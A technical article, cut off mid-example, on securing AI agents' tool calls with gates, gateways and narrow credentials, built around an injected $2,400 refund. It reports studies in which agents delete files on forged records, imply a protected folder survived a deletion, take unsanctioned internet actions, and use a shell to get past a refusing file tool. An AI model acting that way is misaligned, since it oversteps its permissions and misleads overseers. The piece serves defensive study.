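# Securing AI agents' tool calls and external integrations beyond API authentication

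## How an agent calls a tool, and what API authentication checks

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a task, requests an action, reads the result, and repeats until the task ends. The model produces only text, so developers give it tools, which are functions that other software runs to do jobs such as sending an email, querying a database or moving money through a payments company. Agents reach most of these tools through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program accepts from another. Before serving a request, an API usually requires a credential, a key or token that identifies the caller and its permissions.

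Credentials suit programs whose behaviour a programmer has fixed in advance. A billing script with permission to issue refunds does so only in the cases its programmer specified. An agent with the same permission decides on each refund as it runs, based on text it has just read, some of which comes from strangers. The credential check still confirms the caller's identity and broad permission, but not whether a particular call, with its amount and destination, is part of the agent's task. Securing an agent's tool calls beyond API authentication means checking this for each call before it runs.

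Suppose an online shop has a support agent that answers tickets and can issue refunds. The agent holds a token with the scope "write refunds". A scope is a named permission attached to a credential. The shop also has a policy, the rules it wants every tool call to obey. The policy allows a refund only for the order in the open ticket, up to the amount the customer paid, and to the original payment method. The order cost $60, but a message in the ticket asks for a refund of $2,400 to another account.

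### The agent loop

Each turn of the loop begins when the shop's application sends the model a context containing the shop's standing instructions, the text of the ticket and a list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, description and schema, which formally specifies the tool's arguments and their types. The model replies with either ordinary text or a tool call, which is structured data consisting of a tool name and arguments. When the model calls a tool, the application runs the matching function with those arguments, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model stops calling tools. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps, and one of its example tools issues refunds for lost orders.

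According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "the model never runs anything on its own." To propose a refund, for example, the model outputs a tool name and a handful of values, and other code pays the refund. Before that code runs, a program called a gate can compare the values with a rule and allow the call, refuse it or hold it for a person to review.

A tool call can match its schema and still contain the wrong value. OpenAI offers a strict mode that keeps the model's calls within the schema, and recommends that developers always turn it on. Strict mode prevents missing fields and words where numbers belong, but if the schema only requires a number, it allows 2,400 as well as 60.

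Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval, code execution and tool search on its own servers. The deployer's application usually receives the call and its result together, so it can't stop an individual call. A shop can still choose whether to enable such a tool. The shop's own application executes the refund tool, so the shop can inspect every proposed refund.

### The Model Context Protocol

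Developers can write every tool themselves, but many connect to tools written by others through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to discover and call external tools. Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024, and the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes it as the de facto standard.

MCP divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application that runs the agent. It holds the conversation, passes material to the model, and creates one client for each server it connects to. Each client carries messages between the host and its server. An MCP server offers the tools, and may run on the same machine or on another company's computers. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and consent, and states that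 servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. This is sensible for privacy, but it means that in the refund example, a payments company's MCP server receives the order number, amount and destination without the ticket. The host has both the proposed call and the request it is supposed to serve.

The traffic itself is simple. A client asks a server for its list of tools, and the host puts the names, descriptions and schemas into the model's context. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server a request to call it. Following the format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), and leaving out the version and identity metadata that must accompany every request, the call for the larger refund might look like this:

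```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": "A-1047",
      "amount": 2400,
      "destination": "account ending 8812"
    }
  }
}
```

The request doesn't include the $60 the customer paid or the card they used. The server also can't rely on an earlier exchange for background. The July 2026 revision of the protocol removed the opening handshake and the session identifier, so each request is now sent independently (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

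The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model may find and invoke them automatically. It also states that a human should always be able to deny a call. In internet standards, "should" marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, and the protocol does not prescribe how to ask the human. An application can therefore comply with MCP and still process every refund without showing it to anyone.

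### Keys, tokens and scopes

When the request reaches the payments service, the service must establish who is calling (authentication) and what that caller may do (authorization). People often use "API authentication" to mean both, because a single credential commonly serves both purposes.

The simplest credential is an API key, a long secret string that a service issues to an account and the caller sends with each request. Larger services often use OAuth, a standard for granting limited access to an account without giving away its password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, explains that when people shared passwords, the outside application had to store the password and gained far more access than it needed, and the owner could cut it off only by changing the password, which cut off every other application too. In Hardt's example, a customer wants a printing service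 to fetch photos from a photo-sharing site. With OAuth, she logs in at a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. That server gives the printing service an access token, a string that stands for a specific scope and lifetime of access.

The shop's arrangement has the same parts. The shop is the resource owner, the payments API is the resource server, and the agent's application is the client (in OAuth's sense of the word, which is wider than MCP's). The payments company's authorization server issues an access token after someone at the shop approves the connection. The application attaches this token to each request, and the payments API validates the token before serving the request. The application can also hold a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token with the same or narrower scope when the old one expires.

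A token can also have an audience, the service or services for which the authorization server issued it, so that a token for the payments company is useless at the email provider. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving each token an audience and the least privilege that its use requires. It requires the receiving service to verify, on every request, that the token was meant for that service and for that action on that resource. It also points to the `authorization_details` parameter, which lets a client request permissions for particular resources and actions. MCP adopts much of this scheme, although Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) leaves authorization optional.

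OAuth reduces how often access policies are evaluated. In the older model, each service evaluated its policies on every API call, so an organisation had to copy the policies to all its services or have them consult a central policy server each time. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, the draft successor to the 2012 standard, explain that under OAuth the authorization server evaluates the policies only when it creates a token. If the token represents the access granted, the service that receives it "only needs to validate the access token". This saves work for most software, but it means that the decision to let the support agent write refunds may date from the day somebody at the shop connected the payments account, long before the ticket existed.

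Hardt and colleagues caution that OAuth is an authorization protocol and does not define what a service would need to authenticate a user. A valid token shows that someone granted the application access, but it is not evidence that that person, or anyone else, wants the refund the application is now requesting from the payments API.

### Prompt injection

The message that asks for $2,400 can be plain text with no malicious code, and the agent has to read the ticket to do its job. If the model acts on the message as though the shop had given the order, this is a prompt injection, in which the model follows text in material the agent reads, such as an email or a tool result, as if it were an instruction. The news site The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

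The name recalls SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately. Language models offer no such separation, which is the central point of *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Developers can try to detect injected text, label data as data, or train a model to give instructions priority, but these methods all add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's warning that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

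### The confused deputy

The NCSC calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that holds legitimate authority and is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described the incident in *The Confused Deputy*, published in 1988.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so the engineers had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and opened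 the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could not reject every file in SYSX, since some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could reject the billing file by name, but then someone would have to change the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare let the compiler choose between its own authority and the customer's, but soon found applications that needed more than two authorities. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, until they took fourteen "ands" and "ors" to write down. Hardy argues that the underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one to use for a given write.

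Security engineers call the compiler's kind of permission ambient authority. The program names an object and an action, and the system checks whether that program may, in general, do such a thing. The name carries no permission, so it does not matter who supplied it. Similarly, the "write refunds" permission on the shop's token applies to whatever order number, amount and account appear in the arguments.

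A capability combines the name of one object with permission to use it, in a reference that a program cannot forge. In Hardy's solution, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would pass in one for the debugging file. A customer without a capability for the billing records could not have directed the compiler to them.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that needs to remember a shopping basket between calls returns an identifier, which the model passes as an ordinary argument in later calls. For servers that authenticate their callers, the MCP guidance describes such an identifier as "a name, not a capability" and advises the server to check on every call that the caller is authorized to use it.

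According to The Record, the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models. That seems right for the model itself. Hardy's compiler had separate code for its statistics and its debugging output, so a programmer could attach a different authority to each, but a model takes in the shop's instructions and the customer's message as one stretch of text. A developer can still get some of the effect of a capability with ordinary code around the model. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. It gives the example of a refund, where an application that has the order number can offer a `submit_refund()` tool with no parameters and supply the order in code. OpenAI gives this advice to reduce the model's work, not as a security measure, but a message in a ticket cannot alter an argument that the model never writes.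 The shop could fix the payment method in the same way. The amount is harder because shops also make partial refunds, and if the model has to propose a figure, something still has to check it against the $60.

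## Why a valid credential does not stop an out-of-policy call

The $2,400 refund is an out-of-policy call, meaning the service would accept it but the shop's policy forbids it. Suppose the model follows the message in the ticket and proposes the refund, and the shop has no gate. The shop's application then attaches the token and sends the request to the payments API, where the usual controls are all correctly configured.

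| Control | What it checks | The $2,400 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Nobody read or changed the request on its way | Passes: the amount arrives exactly as the model wrote it |
| Token validity | The authorization server issued this token, and it is still in force | Passes: the shop connected its account in the ordinary way |
| Audience | The token is for this API | Passes: it is a token for the payments company |
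| Scope | The token carries the permission "write refunds" | Passes: every refund needs the same scope |
| Argument format | The required fields are present and of the right type | Passes: 2,400 is a number and the account is text |
| Rate limit | The caller has not sent too many requests | Passes: this is a single refund |

The shop could tighten two of these controls. A schema can set a maximum amount, and since July 2026 MCP schemas can also contain conditions (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). But a schema is fixed, and the right maximum varies by order. For this order it is $60. Rate limits have also become easier to apply, because each HTTP request now carries the tool's name in a header, where a rate limiter can read it without opening the request body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A limit of ten refunds an hour would reduce the losses from an attack that needed hundreds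 of refunds, but it would not stop this attack, which needs only one.

### Where out-of-policy calls come from

Prompt injection can cause an out-of-policy call, but so can model error when nobody is attacking the agent. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) reports a test in which ten models were given a tool for deleting files and a routine maintenance note that asked for nothing. GPT-4.1-mini called the deletion tool in 84 of 150 trials and GPT-4.1-nano in 79, while the other eight models never did. A service that receives one of these calls cannot distinguish it from a deletion that somebody wanted.

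The remaining cause is a permission wider than the task. It determines which bad calls the service will accept, though it does not make the model propose them. One example is the MCP server for GitHub, where developers store code in projects called repositories. According to the NSA, users grant the server's tools blanket access to act on their behalf, which can include reading and writing in all their private and public repositories. This allowed malicious or compromised tools to read sensitive content in a private repository and publish it in a public one without the user's knowledge. Every call in that sequence uses a valid token within its scope. A developer's agent has good reasons to read private repositories and to write to public ones, and the harm comes from copying private content into a public repository.

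An agent can also misuse broad access while pursuing its assigned task, with no outsider involved. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an evaluation of seven models over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had turned off the developers' filters against misuse, and some prompts wrongly led the agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge within its limits, so the figures do not show how often agents in ordinary products would behave this way. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI had given them internet access to download tools, and they used it for something else without breaking out of their isolated test environment.

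AISI concluded that containment should not depend on the model restraining itself. In October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that AISI had tightened internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how the evaluations are designed before resuming most of the work.

### What MCP's authorization revisions fixed

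The November 2024 version of MCP had no comprehensive authorization framework. The March 2025 revision added one based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), which gave clients and servers a common way to obtain and present tokens.

The June 2025 MCP revision dealt with tokens that end up at the wrong server. A host may connect to many MCP servers, and a malicious one could try to collect a token that works elsewhere. The revision classified MCP servers as OAuth resource servers, which accept tokens but do not issue them. It also required clients to use resource indicators (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A resource indicator names the server the token is for, so that the authorization server can set the token's audience.

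In November 2025 the protocol added support for finding authorization servers that use OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, and let clients request scopes in stages. The shop's agent could start with permission only to read orders. When it first tried to issue a refund, the server would reply with the scopes the call needs, and the client would request them. Model Context Protocol (2025) tells clients to treat the server's list as authoritative for the current request. The agent therefore has fewer permissions until it attempts a call that needs more, but an injected refund call triggers the scope request just as a legitimate one does.

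The July 2026 revision mostly addresses confusion between authorization servers. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) describes a mix-up attack, in which an attacker who controls one authorization server tricks a client into sending it a code or token issued by an honest server. If a response names an issuer, clients must now compare it with the issuer they recorded at the start. They must also store their credentials separately for each issuer and register again if a service moves to a different issuer. The maintainers consider the attack more prevalent in MCP than elsewhere because a single client often deals with many servers.

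These were real weaknesses, and a shop that ignores the fixes could have its token stolen. But the fixes all concern how a client obtains a token and where the token works. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes authorization as operating "at the transport level", meaning on the connection that carries the call. A fully compliant payments server would verify that the shop's token is genuine, that the right issuer created it for this server, and that it covers refunds, and would then pay the $2,400. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, notes that the 2026 refinements "do not introduce fundamentally new authorization concepts". The scheme does not cover servers that communicate with the host through a local process's standard input and output, as many on the user's own machine do. Those servers take their credentials from the local environment.

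### How far narrower credentials go

The shop can limit its agent's credential by time, destination, permission, and transaction details instead of giving the agent a long-lived token that covers every possible refund.

The simplest measure is to make access tokens short-lived, as MCP's security rules recommend. For applications that cannot store a secret securely, the rules also require the authorization server to replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. In May 2026 the NSA complained that the core specification did not require tokens to expire. A ten-minute token limits what a thief can do with a stolen copy, but it does little about an agent that has read a malicious ticket, because the agent makes its call within seconds and its application can always obtain another token.

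Resource indicators do not stop the $2,400 refund either, since the payments company is exactly where the request should go.

Token exchange is an OAuth extension that lets an application trade one token for another with fewer scopes or a different audience. The new token can also identify both the user and the program acting for that user. This helps when one service calls another. For example, an MCP server that relies on another company's API must not pass on the client's token, and needs a separate one for that API. The shop could use token exchange to give its agent a refund token only while a ticket is open, and its logs would then show which agent acted for which user. But the token's permission would still be "write refunds", so it wouldn't stop the agent from issuing a refund that breaks the shop's policy.

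Rich authorization requests, the OAuth extension behind the `authorization_details` parameter, come much closer to the shop's policy, because the authorization server can tie a token to a single transaction. The standard's own examples include a payment with an amount, a currency and the payee's account. For the support ticket, the details might look like this:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
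    "type": "refund",
    "order_id": "A-1047",
    "maximum": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "60.00" },
    "payee": "original payment method"
  }]
}
```

A payments API that enforced these details would refuse the $2,400 refund, and any refund to the account ending 8812. But if the application copies the amount and payee from the model's proposal, it will request a token for $2,400 and may well receive one. To arrive at $60 instead, the shop needs ordinary code that looks up the order and calculates what it owes the customer. This code is already much of a gate. The payments company must also support the extension, and a person or system must approve a new authorization for each ticket.

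Even a narrow and valid token can allow unwanted calls, as Leong found with a gate for file deletions. The gate admitted only signed records into the model's context, and it ran a deletion only if the surrounding software held a token for the target folder. Leong then simulated a confused deputy by having a legitimate component sign text that an attacker had written. The token covered one temporary folder. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried 83 times to delete files outside it, and the gate refused every attempt. When the attacker's text named files inside the folder, the deletion went ahead in 31 of 42 trials. That rose to 36 of 42 when Leong raised an output length limit that had been cutting off some of Claude's calls. The gate had no information that distinguished a deletion the attacker induced from one the owner wanted.

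The same experiment shows that enforcing a narrow folder permission requires checking where a path actually leads. In 34 of the attempts, the model used a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) that was inside the permitted folder but led outside it. A check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34, but the gate refused them because it followed each link to its real location before deciding.

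### What the API can enforce by itself

A payments engineer might object that the shop's problem is ordinary authorization done badly. The payments company has a record of the original charge, so its API can refuse any refund that is larger than that charge or goes to a different account. Neither check requires any special handling for language models.

This objection is correct for the $2,400 refund. The payments company should make that check, and its API is a good place for it because the rule then covers every caller, including applications whose developers forgot to write one. The objection is weaker for calls that stay within the cap.

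Suppose the $60 order was for two items, and the customer writes that a $15 mug arrived broken. The agent refunds the full $60 to the original card. The amount doesn't exceed the charge and the card is the right one, so the API accepts the refund. The payments company never receives the ticket, so it can't check that the refund should have covered only the mug.

The request also doesn't record where its arguments came from. An attacker could put someone else's order number in a message and ask for a refund. The order number is real, the shop did take the payment, and the money would go back to the card that paid. The resulting request is the same whether the shop's software took the order number from the open ticket or the model copied it from the attacker's message.

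Other services may also hold relevant facts. If the agent has already asked the warehouse company to send a replacement, the shop's policy probably rules out giving a refund too. The warehouse and payments APIs each correctly accept the call they receive, but neither company has a record of the other's call.

The shop could close these gaps by sending each service the ticket, the source of every argument and a history of the agent's other calls. But that would share customers' messages with every supplier, and each supplier would have to understand the shop's policy. The missing check is arguably still authorization, but it depends on information that the shop has and the API usually lacks.

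### Rules written in the prompt

The model does have the ticket, so the easiest remedy is to instruct it never to refund more than the customer is owed. Such instructions have an effect. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) cites earlier research in which removing one sentence that declared an agent's scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0 to 17.1%.

Yan's own study measured how many written rules are backed by anything other than the model's compliance. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a project's instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. It also has built-in controls, such as permission rules that block a given command even if the model proposes it. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and searched them for words such as "must", "never" and "do not", which produced 4,661 passages. A language model classified 870 of these passages as security rules and matched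 144 of those rules (16.6%) to a built-in control.

Two security practitioners then labelled a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's answers. When they required the control to cover the whole rule, including its conditions and whose approval it needs, 4.4% of the rules had a match. Under looser standards, up to about 16% did.

A permission rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command. No built-in control enforces "Never commit secrets or tokens", because none of them inspects the contents of a commit. Rules with conditions are also hard to enforce. If a project allows `npm publish`, the command that releases a package to the public, only when it is cutting a release, a permission rule can block the command or ask for approval every time, but it can't check whether this is a release. The shop's refund rule has the same problem, because the tool is permitted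 but whether to use it depends on the circumstances.

A rule without a match may still be enforced, because Yan counted only the controls documented for Claude Code, and a team may have its own scripts or automated tests that enforce it. The keyword search also missed about a third of the security rules in a set of files that one of the practitioners read in full. Still, nothing in a CLAUDE.md file marks which rules the software can enforce, so a developer can write "never" and reasonably assume that something will stop the agent.

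Leong tested whether models refuse forbidden tool calls when nothing else blocks them. In one experiment, the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) told the agent it had read-only access, and the user asked for a deletion anyway. None of the three models attempted it. When Leong added a memory record claiming that the agent's permissions had been temporarily elevated, GPT-4.1-mini made the forbidden call in all 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in 3 and GPT-5.5 in none.

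A strict prompt is still worth having. Leong ran 7,500 trials on 15 models under a system prompt that explicitly prohibited deletion, using attack texts generated by another model. The models made the forbidden call in 1.76% of trials overall, and twelve of them never made it. GPT-4.1-mini accounted for most of the failures, making the call in 24% of its trials. The arrangement of messages in the test raised the rate for some models and lowered it for others.

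Small changes in wording can undo the protection. Leong tested two versions of an instruction telling GPT-4.1-mini to examine a forged record before acting. With the shorter version, the model expressed doubt about the record in 141 of 150 trials and deleted files in 6. The longer version listed warning signs to look for but ended by telling the model to proceed with the user's request. With that version, the model expressed no doubt and deleted files in all 150 trials. Under a system prompt that did not forbid deletion, GPT-5.5 ignored forged notices full of urgent capital letters but obeyed calmly worded ones in 81 to 100% of trials. The version of the provider's backend can also change the outcome. With the same kind of prompt and attack, GPT-4.1 made the forbidden call in 1 of 126 trials on one version and in 16 of 74 on another.

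A model can also appear to respect a rule while breaking it. In a larger set of trials across 29 models, the agent had a memory record with an instruction to preserve one project folder. On average, models tried to delete that folder by name in 1.2% of trials. Including calls to delete a parent folder, which would also remove the protected folder, raises the average to 12.9%. Two other models read what the agents wrote in the parent-folder cases and judged that in 62% of those cases, the agent reported a deletion and also stated or implied that the protected folder was safe.

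Leong compared four models with an external check in trials that included a forged record but no token for the deletion. GPT-4.1-mini attempted the forbidden call in 99.4% of trials, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 in all of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. The check refused every attempt. This follows from its design, since the code will not run a deletion without a valid token, and Leong does not present the result as a measure of resistance to a skilled attacker. It is still useful because the refusals did not depend on which model was running. With a valid token, authorised deletions went through in about 98% of trials for the three models that attempted them.

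### What identity and policy each contribute

If an external check is necessary, a deployer needs to know how much of the benefit comes from verifying identity and how much from rules about the call. In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026) tested the same requests while adding layers of checking one at a time. They used ten computer-generated sets, each containing both legitimate requests and attacks.

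The starting point was role-based access control, which grants permissions according to the requester's job. The next layer was tenant binding, which stops members of one customer organisation from reaching another's data on a shared system. An external policy then added a minimum trust level for delegated requests and a limit on the risk score. The last layer verified cryptographic credentials and checked that the program executing the request had not been altered.

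| Checks in force | Attacks prevented | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based access control | 70.5% | 0% |
| With tenant binding | 74.3% | 0% |
| With external policy and risk limit | 76.7% | 4.3% |
| With credential and program checks | 77.5% | 4.3% |

The external policy prevented 6.2 percentage points more attacks than role-based access control, but most of that gain came from tenant binding. This partly supports the payments engineer, since a well-configured conventional system already has tenant binding. The rest of the policy added 2.3 points and wrongly refused about 4% of legitimate requests. In the main set of requests, tightening the risk limit from 75 to 60 raised prevention by 8.4 points but also raised wrongful refusals by 13.9 points.

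Cryptographic checks added 0.8 points. In the main set, this gain came from eight requests whose role, tool and tenant all looked legitimate but whose credentials were forged or belonged to another request. No rule about the call could have caught them. The gain understates the value of identity, because the policy rules rely on the role and tenant in the signed credential, and the experiment assumed both were sound. The credential did not cover the operation or the data requested, so the policy had to check those.

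Nearly a quarter of the attacks passed every layer. These attacks used a permitted tool on permitted data within the requester's own organisation, as the $2,400 refund does. Ali and colleagues designed both the attacks and the policy, so the percentages describe their test set, not the attacks a deployed agent would face.

Ali and colleagues also tested rules based on the user's request, using AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Every recipient, account or other destination in a state-changing call had to appear in the user's request or in the organisation's directory. High-risk actions such as deletion needed a matching word in the request. The researchers replayed the benchmark's reference calls through these rules, as though an agent had obeyed every injection. The rules blocked 523 of the 588 attacks they could assess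 (88.9%) and allowed all the necessary calls in 91 of 97 legitimate tasks. No live model took part, so the test does not show whether an agent would have found another route after a refusal.

In five of the six tasks that the rules disrupted, the agent had to invite a new colleague whose email address it had to read from a web page. The address was in neither the request nor the directory, so the rules treated it like an attacker's. The attacks that got through tended to send harmful content to an acceptable destination, such as a phishing link to a real colleague.

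## Where to put the check so that no call avoids it

A gate can only stop calls that pass through it. The shop could write a flawless refund rule and still lose $2,400 if its agent has another way to reach the payments API.

Computer security has had a standard for this since 1972, when a panel advised the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances would share. Any of those people might write a program to read files they were not cleared for. The panel's report, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), describes a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use a file, device or program with a list of what the user may do. The monitor must check every access, which engineers call complete mediation. The programs it controls must not be able to alter it. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise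 nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson's example of a failure is a Honeywell computer whose hardware did not check every access. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write data elsewhere, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely.

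### Applying the standard to an agent

Coding agents fail the first requirement in much the same way. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, all running the same model. Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the project folder, even in the mode that skips approvals. But it also has a shell tool, which runs text commands on the computer. In all five test runs, the model used the shell to write a file outside the folder, four times after the file tool had refused.

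All three agents could also rewrite their own settings files when approvals were off. The experiment showed only that the files were writable, not that the agents would adopt the changes. Li and colleagues rate hooks, code that runs before each tool call, as tamper-proof. That seems right only if the hook's code and settings are stored where the agent can't write.

The size requirement rules out a language model as the monitor, because nobody can test everything it might do. Ordinary code is better but still hard to verify. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) wrote the core of their gate in Lean, a language that lets programmers prove properties of a program. Their proofs do not cover the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the core.

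Testing alone can miss many faults. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) made small deliberate changes to the code that evaluates rules in Oathpost, a gate Shaw designed. Of the changed versions that loaded, 25% passed every test. Some of those changes may have been harmless, so 25% is an upper limit on the share with faults that the tests missed.

### Four places for the gate

The check can run in a hook, in the MCP client, in a gateway that all the agents share, or in the tool's own server. The information available to it depends on where it runs.

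| | Hook in the agent's process | MCP client | Gateway | Tool's own server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes, if the application passes on the login | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the application sends proof of identity | Often only the owner of the credential |
| Task | Yes, the conversation is in the same application | Yes, through the host | Only what the application sends | No |
| Arguments | For every tool the agent software runs | For calls to MCP servers | For every call that agents send through it | For its own tools |
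| Earlier calls | This agent's | This agent's MCP calls | Those of every agent using the gateway | Its own, from every caller |
| Origin of each value | Yes, if it records results as they arrive | Only for MCP results, unless the host supplies more | Only for results that passed through it | No |

A hook covers the widest range of a single agent's actions, including shell commands, but it can check only the text of a command, not everything the command goes on to do. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent can act and identifies which of them each kind of control can check. Controls inside the agent software miss files and connections that the software opens directly, as well as anything a background process does after its tool call has returned.

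A check in the MCP client covers less, because the agent's shell commands, direct web requests, and calls to functions that the shop's own developers wrote don't pass through it. It can work for a deployer who controls the application and gives the agent no tools outside MCP.

A gateway is a separate service that receives calls from many agents and forwards the ones it allows. It can apply one policy to all of them and count their refunds together, and an agent on another machine can't edit it. Its main weakness is that some calls can bypass it. Toyoda and colleagues' analysis found that a plain gateway is certain to check only one of the 15 paths, tool calls to MCP servers over HTTP. Calls to an MCP server running as a local process bypass it, as do shell commands and direct network connections. The team's experiments agreed with the analysis but tested only four of the paths.

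A gateway can also miss what is wrong with a call that passes through it. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, a 2026 benchmark of MCP-style systems, found that permissions for single calls cannot detect sensitive content in an ordinary argument sent to an approved destination. To stop the agent emailing one customer's address to another customer, the gateway would need a record of where the address came from.

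Every call, whatever its route, reaches the tool's own server before it takes effect. But the server doesn't have the ticket, and a deployer can't assume that it checks permissions consistently. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that some MCP servers check permissions inside each tool, some in the code that routes requests, and some in wrappers around only a few of the tools.

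*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) has the gateway check whether an identity may use a tool, and the tool's own system check which data that identity may access. This division is sensible, but neither check compares a refund with the ticket. For the shop, I would add that comparison to the gateway and have the application send the ticket number from its own records, where the model can't change it.

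A deployer who uses several positions will expect one policy to work the same way in all of them. Shaw ran the same requests through a wrapper in the agent's code, a hook, an MCP gateway and a web proxy. Wherever a position could pass on what the policy needed, the decisions matched, apart from one defect in handling very large numbers. But the gateway could not pass this information on in 1,195 of the 1,540 test cases, and the hook could not in 1,188. The configuration of the test software accounts for most of these failures, but 317 remain for the gateway and 331 for the hook.

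### Closing the other routes

In *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, Ben Greenberg retells a story about a company that had not given an employee's agent an email tool. The agent wrote a script that sent an email through Outlook, using the employee's own access. Greenberg advises starting from an action and listing every route to it. For refunds, the list might include the refund tool, a shell command that contacts the payments API, a browser still logged in to the payments company's website, and a second integration that issues refunds under another name, such as an accounting tool that can reverse a sale.

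*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes three ways to close such routes, from weakest to strongest:

- A program scans the agent's configuration and reports an error if it finds a built-in shell, file or web tool alongside the gateway.
- The deployer puts the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, and gives it no access to the host computer's files.
- The gateway holds the service credentials. The agent refers to each one by a placeholder name, and the gateway inserts the real credential only after it has allowed the call.

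Keeping the credentials in the gateway is the strongest measure because it works even for routes the deployer hasn't thought of. A request that avoids the gateway reaches the payments API without a token, so the API refuses it. Ordinary API authentication then forces every refund through the gateway.

The agent must not be able to read the credentials either. Developers often keep keys in environment variables, settings a program receives when it starts. Li and colleagues found that under all three coding agents, a process could read these variables from another process run by the same user. When they asked the agents to read out such a secret, Codex CLI printed it in all five runs and Claude Code in four of five, while Gemini CLI masked it every time. It is safer to run the gateway on a separate machine, or at least under a separate account.

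If the shop runs its own MCP servers, it can also make them accept connections only from the gateway. *Mandato* (2026) does this with certificates that prove the gateway's identity.

Some routes need no service token. The logged-in browser already has the user's access, so the shop would have to remove that session or block the website. If an agent needs a shell, the shop can isolate the agent's whole environment. *Kairos* (2026) monitors everything that enters or leaves such an environment, whichever interface the agent uses. Monitoring in the kernel, the core of the operating system, also records nearly every action but not its content, so it might show that the agent contacted the payments company but not the amount of the refund.

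If the gateway holds all the credentials, anyone who takes it over gets access to every service behind it. The gateway can also hide which user made a request. AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* warns against running every call with the agent's own permissions, because the service then can't apply limits to individual users.

### One refund through a gateway

Suppose the shop now has a gateway and the agent proposes the $2,400 refund. The agent identifies itself with a token that works only at the gateway. The application sends the open ticket's number and proof of the customer's login. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) stores this kind of information in a signed record at the start of each session. The gateway holds the record, and the model's output cannot change it.

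The gateway parses the call's arguments into an order number, an amount and a destination, and refuses the call if a field is missing, unknown or malformed. It then looks up the order and finds that the customer paid $60 by card and has had no refund. It takes the time from its own clock, which matters for rules with deadlines because the agents that Li and colleagues tested accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs.

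The gateway can apply the rules itself or ask a separate decision service. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a standard form for the question. The standard is widely known as AuthZEN, after the working group that wrote it. It calls the gateway a policy enforcement point and the decision service a policy decision point. A question has a subject, an action and a resource, plus an optional context. For this refund it might look like this:

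```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "customer", "id": "C-208" },
  "action": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "properties": {
      "amount": "2400.00",
      "currency": "USD",
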